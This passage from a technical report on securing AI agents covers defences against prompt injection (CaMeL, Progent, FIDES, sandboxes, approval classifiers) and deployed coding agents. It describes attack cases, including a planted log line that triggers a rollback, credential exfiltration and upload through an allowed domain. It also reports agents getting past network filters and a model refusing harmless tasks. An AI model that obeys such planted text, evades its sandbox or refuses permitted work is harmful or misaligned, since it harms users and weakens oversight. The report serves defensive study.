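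Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never receives the contents of the variables. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. A registry could have the same gap if it includes an action such as `ask_helper` whose argument is free text that another model reads as a request.

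Untrusted data can still determine which of a CaMeL program's existing branches runs. If the program loops over items in an email, the data can also determine how many times a call repeats. Tallam and Miller point out that the number of repetitions can reveal a secret to anyone who sees the calls arrive. They suggest limiting such loops or combining the calls into one.

### Progent and FIDES

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model continue choosing tool calls as it reads but checks each call against a list of rules. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

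A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, and it can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver checks whether the new policy would allow any additional calls. If it would, the change needs human or automated approval. An injection that manipulates the model writing the rules therefore can't add a permission without this approval step.

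On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers set it to automatically approve every expansion of what the rules allowed. The rate was 2.5% when the initial rules stayed fixed, so updating them helped overall. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions.

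Progent doesn't protect against attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires. For example, if a user asks for a hotel booking, hostile text in one listing can lead the agent to choose that hotel. Progent's rules also don't account for earlier actions, so a rule that allows one message to Alice allows a hundred. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people can easily get wrong.

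FIDES, a system from Microsoft, attaches labels to data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for whether data is trustworthy and another for who may see it. The model's context takes the most restrictive combination of the labels on everything in it:

label(context) = label(message 1) ⊔ label(message 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(message n)

The operator ⊔ combines labels, so a single untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. A policy can then block consequential actions, such as sending email to an outside address. To keep the agent useful, FIDES uses the variables of the dual-LLM pattern, but only for data that would otherwise change the context's label.

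FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Without policy checks, practical attacks still worked against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables didn't stop them by itself. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1.

The four defences protect different parts of a choice:

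| Defence | Action | Arguments | Order | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | Limited to the tools chosen in advance | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| CaMeL | Limited to calls in the program | Protected where a policy checks their source | Fixed by the program, though data can select a branch | Data can control the length of a loop |
| Progent | Limited to tools the current rules allow | Protected where a rule restricts them | Not protected, unless the rules change between calls | Not protected |
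| FIDES | Protected if the policy requires a trusted context | Protected where a policy checks their labels | Protected for the same actions | Protected for the same actions |

Costa and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of task. If S(d) is the set of call sequences and final answers that solve a task when the data is d, the task is data-independent when

⋂_d S(d) ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one solution works whatever the data contains. Sending a fixed reminder to a known address is data-independent. "Complete the tasks due today on my to-do list" isn't, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Defences that fix the calls in advance suit the first kind much better. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent that ignores all instructions in its data would fail some of the tasks.

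### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that researchers can easily build a defence that stops one attack and little else. Even choosing the best of four attack wordings for each AgentDojo case raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o by about ten percentage points.

Automated attackers can succeed more often by revising their text after each failure. *IterInject* raised the success rate on its DeepSeek model from 32.9% to 47.8%, and on MiniMax from 16.1% to 26.5%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter for detecting injections. The filter stopped every attack in the fixed set, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the fixed attack achieved with no filter. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

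*AutoDojo* also found that attacks worked better when users left more decisions to the agent. In the banking tasks, an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 66.7% of cases when the user left the action open, 13.9% when the request was fully specified, and 23.2% for requests in between.

People can also find attacks that a fixed set lacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker often can't, but they also had to make the agent hide what it had done, which a real attacker may not need to do. At a rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 independent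 attempts.

GPT-5.5's score of zero on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that it resists prompt injection in general, as Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn. With no successful attacks in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends to 0.4%, and that interval applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark.

Adapting the wording of an injection is less useful against CaMeL, because text in an email can't add a call to a program that has already been written. An attacker would do better to target something the guarantee doesn't cover, such as an unchecked argument, a branch or a second agent. The few attacks that got past CaMeL came from a fixed set that wasn't designed to exploit the boundary between agents, so an attacker who knew about that boundary might succeed more often.

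### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Attackers can also spread a harmful task over several calls. *STAC* (2025) uses a language model to generate attacks of two to six calls in which every call except the last looks harmless by itself. To stop these and other compositional attacks, a gate has to check the earlier calls as well as the current one.

*AgentLAB* (2026) combines several planted texts in one attack. In one example, a user asks the agent to read a web page. The page contains an instruction to look for two codes in a colleague's inbox. The attack then leads the agent to the attacker's website, which displays a false error and presents changing a Slack workspace's membership as the fix. One model plans the sequence, and another rewrites the planted texts when the agent stops making progress.

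CaMeL's usual policies check one call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about a whole task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through it. One of their rules, for security teams, covers cases where a quarantined model has supplied the name of a computer to disconnect:

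on every path, `isolate_host` does not run until `confirm_host` has run.

If a path breaks the rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which can write a corrected program. The software treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

An operator could use the same method to require that `run_tests` comes before `publish_release`. This would enforce the order of the calls, but it wouldn't ensure that the tests passed or that the files stayed the same afterwards. The orchestrator would have to check both when the calls run.

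### A log file that asks for a rollback

Suppose the operator adds two actions to the example registry. `read_log` returns recent lines from the application's log, and `rollback` replaces the current release with the previous one. Neither takes arguments. The log shows errors in the billing code, and a release manager asks the agent to read the log and run the tests for whatever is failing.

The application logs the username from every failed login. An outsider has entered a fake notice from the maintainers as a username, saying that the current release is damaging customer data and that the agent must roll back before running any tests. The agent calls `rollback` instead of `run_tests`. The gate allows the call because release managers are allowed to roll back, and customers lose a security fix released the day before.

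A precondition could prevent this. The gate might allow `rollback` only when a separate monitoring service has reported an error rate above 5% for ten minutes. The model would still make the wrong choice, but the gate would block the rollback while the release was healthy. The measurement has to come from a source the attacker can't control. If outsiders could raise the error rate by sending broken requests, they could satisfy the precondition. The gate would also block a legitimate rollback for a fault the service doesn't measure, such as wrong prices.

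A committed plan would contain `read_log` followed by `run_tests`, so `rollback` couldn't run. The planted line could still change which of the six test suites the agent runs, but that choice carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information. The protection would be much weaker if the manager had asked the agent to fix whatever was wrong, because the plan would then need a branch containing `rollback`, and the log's contents would determine whether the agent took it.

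A data-flow rule has to apply to the decision to roll back, because `rollback` has no arguments whose sources the rule could check. A rule like those in FIDES could refuse `rollback` once the model has read the log. It would also refuse when an accurate log showed a real disaster, because the label records where the text came from, not whether it is true.

Human approval would let the release manager reject the rollback before it runs. This works best if the manager sees the monitoring data and not only the agent's explanation, which may repeat the attacker's false claim.

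| Control | Planted line, healthy release | Honest log, failing release |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The gate refuses the rollback | The gate allows it if the monitoring service confirms the fault |
| Committed plan without `rollback` | The rollback can't run | The agent can only report the problem |
| Data-flow rule on the context | The gate refuses the rollback | The gate refuses it and a person has to step in |
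| Human approval | A person decides | A person decides |

The committed plan is the best choice for this request because the manager has already said what to do. For an agent that has to decide for itself how to respond to a fault, a precondition combined with human approval makes more sense. People who are asked for approval often can start agreeing without reading the requests, a problem the CaMeL paper acknowledges. Tallam and Miller suggest requiring full approval only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. In this registry, `rollback` and `publish_release` would need approval, but tests and documentation would not.

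### Wrong choices without an attacker

An agent may also roll back a healthy release when nobody has planted anything in the log. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trustworthy. The model that Koutidis and colleagues tested made the same kind of mistake when it blocked an address instead of disabling a user.

AgentDojo gives only a rough idea of how often agents take wrong actions without an attack. With one agent and no attack, GPT-5.5 failed 11.3% of the user tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-4.1 24.7%. Claude Fable 5 failed 26.8%, partly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps after recognising features of a security test. These rates are probably much higher than the rate of wrong actions, because an agent can also fail by giving a wrong answer, calling a tool with a bad argument or stopping too soon.

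Even a low error rate on clean logs matters when attacks are rare, because those errors can outnumber the ones attacks cause. Suppose the agent wrongly chooses `rollback` for 2% of clean logs and 40% of logs with a planted line, a steering effect of 38 percentage points. If one log in 1,000 contains a planted line, 1,000 runs will produce about 20 wrong rollbacks from clean logs and 0.4 from attacks. If an attacker can plant the line in every log, the same number of runs will produce about 400 wrong rollbacks.

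The precondition would block wrong rollbacks of both kinds while the release was healthy, because it doesn't depend on why the model chose the action. A filter that searches for planted instructions would help only against the attacks.

An operator can estimate the baseline by running the agent on old logs in a test environment and counting the rollbacks that a release manager wouldn't have made. If there are none in 300 independent runs, the true rate is probably below 1%.

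## What deployed coding agents show

Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and Cursor are coding agents that developers use in their ordinary work. All four let the model write shell commands, so none of them limits the model to a closed registry of tools. They control these commands through permission rules, sandboxes, and approval by a person or another model. The companies that make them have published some figures on how people use these controls, often without describing how they measured them.

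### How four products combine the controls

Claude Code has typed tools for reading, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages, along with a Bash tool that accepts any command. Users can write rules that allow a call, refuse it or make Claude Code ask first, and a refusal always takes priority. A rule such as `Bash(git log *)` compares the text of a command with a pattern. A line containing several commands runs without a prompt only if each command is permitted. Anthropic warns that a rule against a program "isn't a security boundary around the program", because the model can start the same program with a differently written command. The company recommends its sandbox for firm limits on file and network access.

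Users have to turn that sandbox on. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not the built-in file tools. By default, commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, but they can write only to the working directory and need approval for each new network domain. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. The model can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the normal approval process. An organisation can disable both fallbacks.

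Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual settings let the model edit files and run commands in the project's folder without asking, with network access off. Codex asks before going beyond those limits. The sandbox also makes the project's version-control data and Codex's own settings read-only. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal them.

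Gemini CLI has rules that allow a tool call, deny it or ask the user. An example in Google's *Policy engine* matches shell commands that begin with `git status`. Gemini CLI also offers several kinds of sandbox. Google considers the one that runs containers on gVisor the strongest, but it works only on Linux and users have to select it explicitly, according to *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*.

In Cursor's Auto-review mode, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, and other shell commands run in a sandbox when possible. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, reviews the remaining calls. Allowlist mode has no classifier, and its sandbox is optional. Run Everything mode has neither a classifier nor a sandbox.

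| Product | Shell text from the model | Other tools | Sandbox for shell commands | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | File, search and web tools | Optional | Undated, mentions version 2.1.292 |
| Codex | Yes | Web search and connected apps | On by default | Undated, mentions version 0.115 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Tools that rules can refer to by name | Several types available | Undated |
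| Cursor | Yes | File reading, search and web tools | Depends on the mode | Undated, with a sandbox report from February 2026 |

These defaults change often, so an operator should check them against the installed version.

Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over a very detailed allowlist so that agents could run commands with fewer interruptions. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) hopes to go further and train agents on the limits of their sandbox, so that they can write whole programs instead of only calling tools. The argument for a sandbox is good for general programming, where nobody can list every useful command in advance, but weaker for a job like running tests and publishing releases, which needs only a few commands. A sandbox that gives the agent access to the release server can't distinguish a release the user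 wanted from one prompted by a planted message.

### Turning a general agent into a restricted one

An operator can make Claude Code behave more like a registry. A rule that denies all use of Bash also removes the tool from the model's input. The operator can then supply a small tool such as `run_tests` through the Model Context Protocol and remove the built-in tools that the job doesn't need. Confinement would depend on that tool's code and any remaining built-in tools.

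An operator can also keep Bash but permit only exact commands. A rule without a wildcard matches one command, and in `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses any call that would normally lead to a permission prompt. But unless the operator adds rules against them, a built-in set of read-only commands, including `cat` and `grep`, still runs without a prompt, so the effective allowlist is longer than the one the operator wrote.

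The rules also need protection. Anthropic explains that users can install an extension, called a mod, that approves calls automatically. On a computer without centrally managed settings or a business login, such a mod can approve a call that a rule refuses. The University of Vermont tells its staff and students that they can't override a refusal set by the university but can widen the sandbox's access to files, because Claude Code merges sandbox settings from different sources.

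Many users choose rules that are too broad to confine the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some Bash commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code it receives. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of active users had rules this broad.

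A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. These figures come from Anthropic's own records of one product, but they show that users often use an allowlist to avoid permission prompts. An operator who wants to confine an agent has to write the allowlist and prevent the agent's users from extending it.

### What approval rates measure

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, based on telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back. The company's August 2026 announcement puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic doesn't say which users or dates either figure covers, so the increase doesn't establish that people became less careful.

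A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only 1% of requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 99%. Measuring whether people notice dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. It recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research company, and each worked on a coding task in a test environment. At some point, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

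The sample is too large for chance to explain such a low rate. It is less certain that the testers behaved like developers protecting their own work. They knew someone was evaluating them and had no real files to lose, which might have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing human approval with an automated reviewer. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence that people overlook dangerous commands than the approval rate is.

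People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. Some of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another way to write the program. But the difference supports asking for approval rarely and about something the user can judge.

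### Replacing the human reviewer with a model

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, sends the riskier actions to a classifier instead of a person. In October, the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

In the original version of Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier. The classifier, a language model, makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each remaining action. If the answer is no, the model evaluates the action again with written reasoning before Claude Code blocks it. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode also suspends rules that allow an interpreter to run any code, because that code would otherwise bypass the classifier.

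The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, which is similar to the protection in the action-selector pattern. But the agent has read the file, and its next command may contain text that the attacker wrote. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier also lacks the tool results that would show whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

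Unlike most of the gates in earlier tests, this one tries to judge whether the user wanted the action, so it addresses selection as well as permission. Anthropic tested the original version on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
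| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In that case, the agent has made a selection failure, and the classifier has misinterpreted the request in a similar way.

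Auto mode did better in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they blocked. Both allowed the other 110. Sistla and colleagues had found a similar rate with an open version of the classifier. Models did far worse as gates in Jing's experiment, though both studies scored their results differently.

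Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily.

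Outside companies helped with two further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

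Trajectory Labs, another outside company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which *Auto-review* describes as a separate agent that decides on requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. Actions inside the sandbox don't need its approval. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, Codex doesn't run the action. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with this reviewer and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two companies' products because Anthropic commissioned the test, the test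 left out both companies' browser protections, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

A classifier is a sensible replacement for a person who approves almost everything. It can't confine an agent, because its decisions depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### How far sandboxes reduce prompts

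A sandbox can reduce permission prompts without anyone having to judge each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

The two percentages measure different things, since an agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt. The products also started with different rules about when to ask for permission. Neither company reports how many sessions it measured, over what period, or how it chose the comparison group. People who turn on a sandbox may also do different work from people who don't. Sandboxes plausibly reduce interruptions considerably, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for other settings.

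The figures also don't measure how much harm the sandboxes prevent. People might read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, which would fit the decline in attention that Anthropic saw over long sessions, but neither company reports testing this.

When a sandbox refuses a command, the error message should explain why. Cursor's engineers noticed that agents kept repeating a blocked command without asking for more permission. They changed the error message to name the restriction and, in some cases, to suggest requesting wider access. Agents then recovered much better in Cursor's internal tests. An orchestrator with a registry can give the same kind of explanation, but it should suggest requesting wider access only when that access is available.

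### Failures in products and tests

According to security advisories, command allowlists in several products have let through commands the developers meant to block. Such flaws are unsurprising because a checker and a shell can interpret the same text differently. An advisory is good evidence that a failure can happen, since someone has usually reproduced it, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in use.

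The number of advisories depends on how hard people look and what they publish:

advisories = flaws in the product × share found × share published

A product with more advisories isn't necessarily less secure, because the count also depends on how many flaws researchers find and publish. If they find and publish half of one product's 20 flaws and 5% of another's 100, the first will have 10 advisories and the second 5, even though the second is less secure. Products with open code or rewards for reporting flaws tend to attract more scrutiny. Advisories also rarely state how many commands the product handled or how many people ran the affected version, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from them.

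The same limits apply to the failures Anthropic describes in *How we contain Claude across products*, but the company explains them in enough detail for other designers to learn from. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, it received three reports of flaws in code that Claude Code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command that a stranger could have put there. It now reads those settings only after the user agrees. Gemini CLI has a similar safeguard, but Google's *Trusted Folders* states that it is off by default. An orchestrator with a registry would have the same flaw if it loaded the registry from the project's folder.

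Another failure affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine with a list of permitted network addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's own service. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Singh and Srinivasa found the same weakness in their small experiments, but this case involved a product that people were using. Anthropic's new filter accepts only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

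Anthropic says that established components such as gVisor were dependable and that its own network filter was the part that failed. The orchestrator in a registry design is also custom software, which is a good reason to keep it small and test it thoroughly.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested what happens when the user unknowingly supplies the attack. The researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. A check based on the user's intentions had little basis for blocking the request, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access can stop this attack. In the example registry, the pasted text could still have caused an unwanted release, but none of the four actions accepts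 an address or a file to send.

In two incidents in 2026, leading AI developers believed a boundary around their agents was working when it wasn't. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. These incidents don't show how often customers' agents escape their limits, but they support testing each limit from inside the environment before an agent uses it.

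### Version tags and pinned code

Pinning protects against a different failure, in which approved software changes after review. Anthropic points out that a user can read and pin a tool installed on their own computer, but the supplier of a remote tool can change it at any time.

In March 2025, an attacker changed version tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component used in automated builds on GitHub, to point to malicious code. Projects that relied on those tags could then run the malicious code, while a project pinned to an earlier commit, a saved version of the code, would have kept running that version. This shows that attackers do exploit movable tags, but one case can't establish how common such attacks are or how much harm pinning prevents overall.

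A commit pin works much like an image digest because both are hashes of the content. However, Git usually uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have deliberately produced two different files with the same hash. Images normally use the stronger SHA-256.

A commit's hash covers the source files, a description of the change and a reference to the previous commit. Unlike an image's hash, it doesn't cover the interpreter and system libraries. A component pinned by commit may therefore still download the latest version of a library or start a container from a movable tag. To keep everything that runs from changing, the operator has to pin these dependencies as well.
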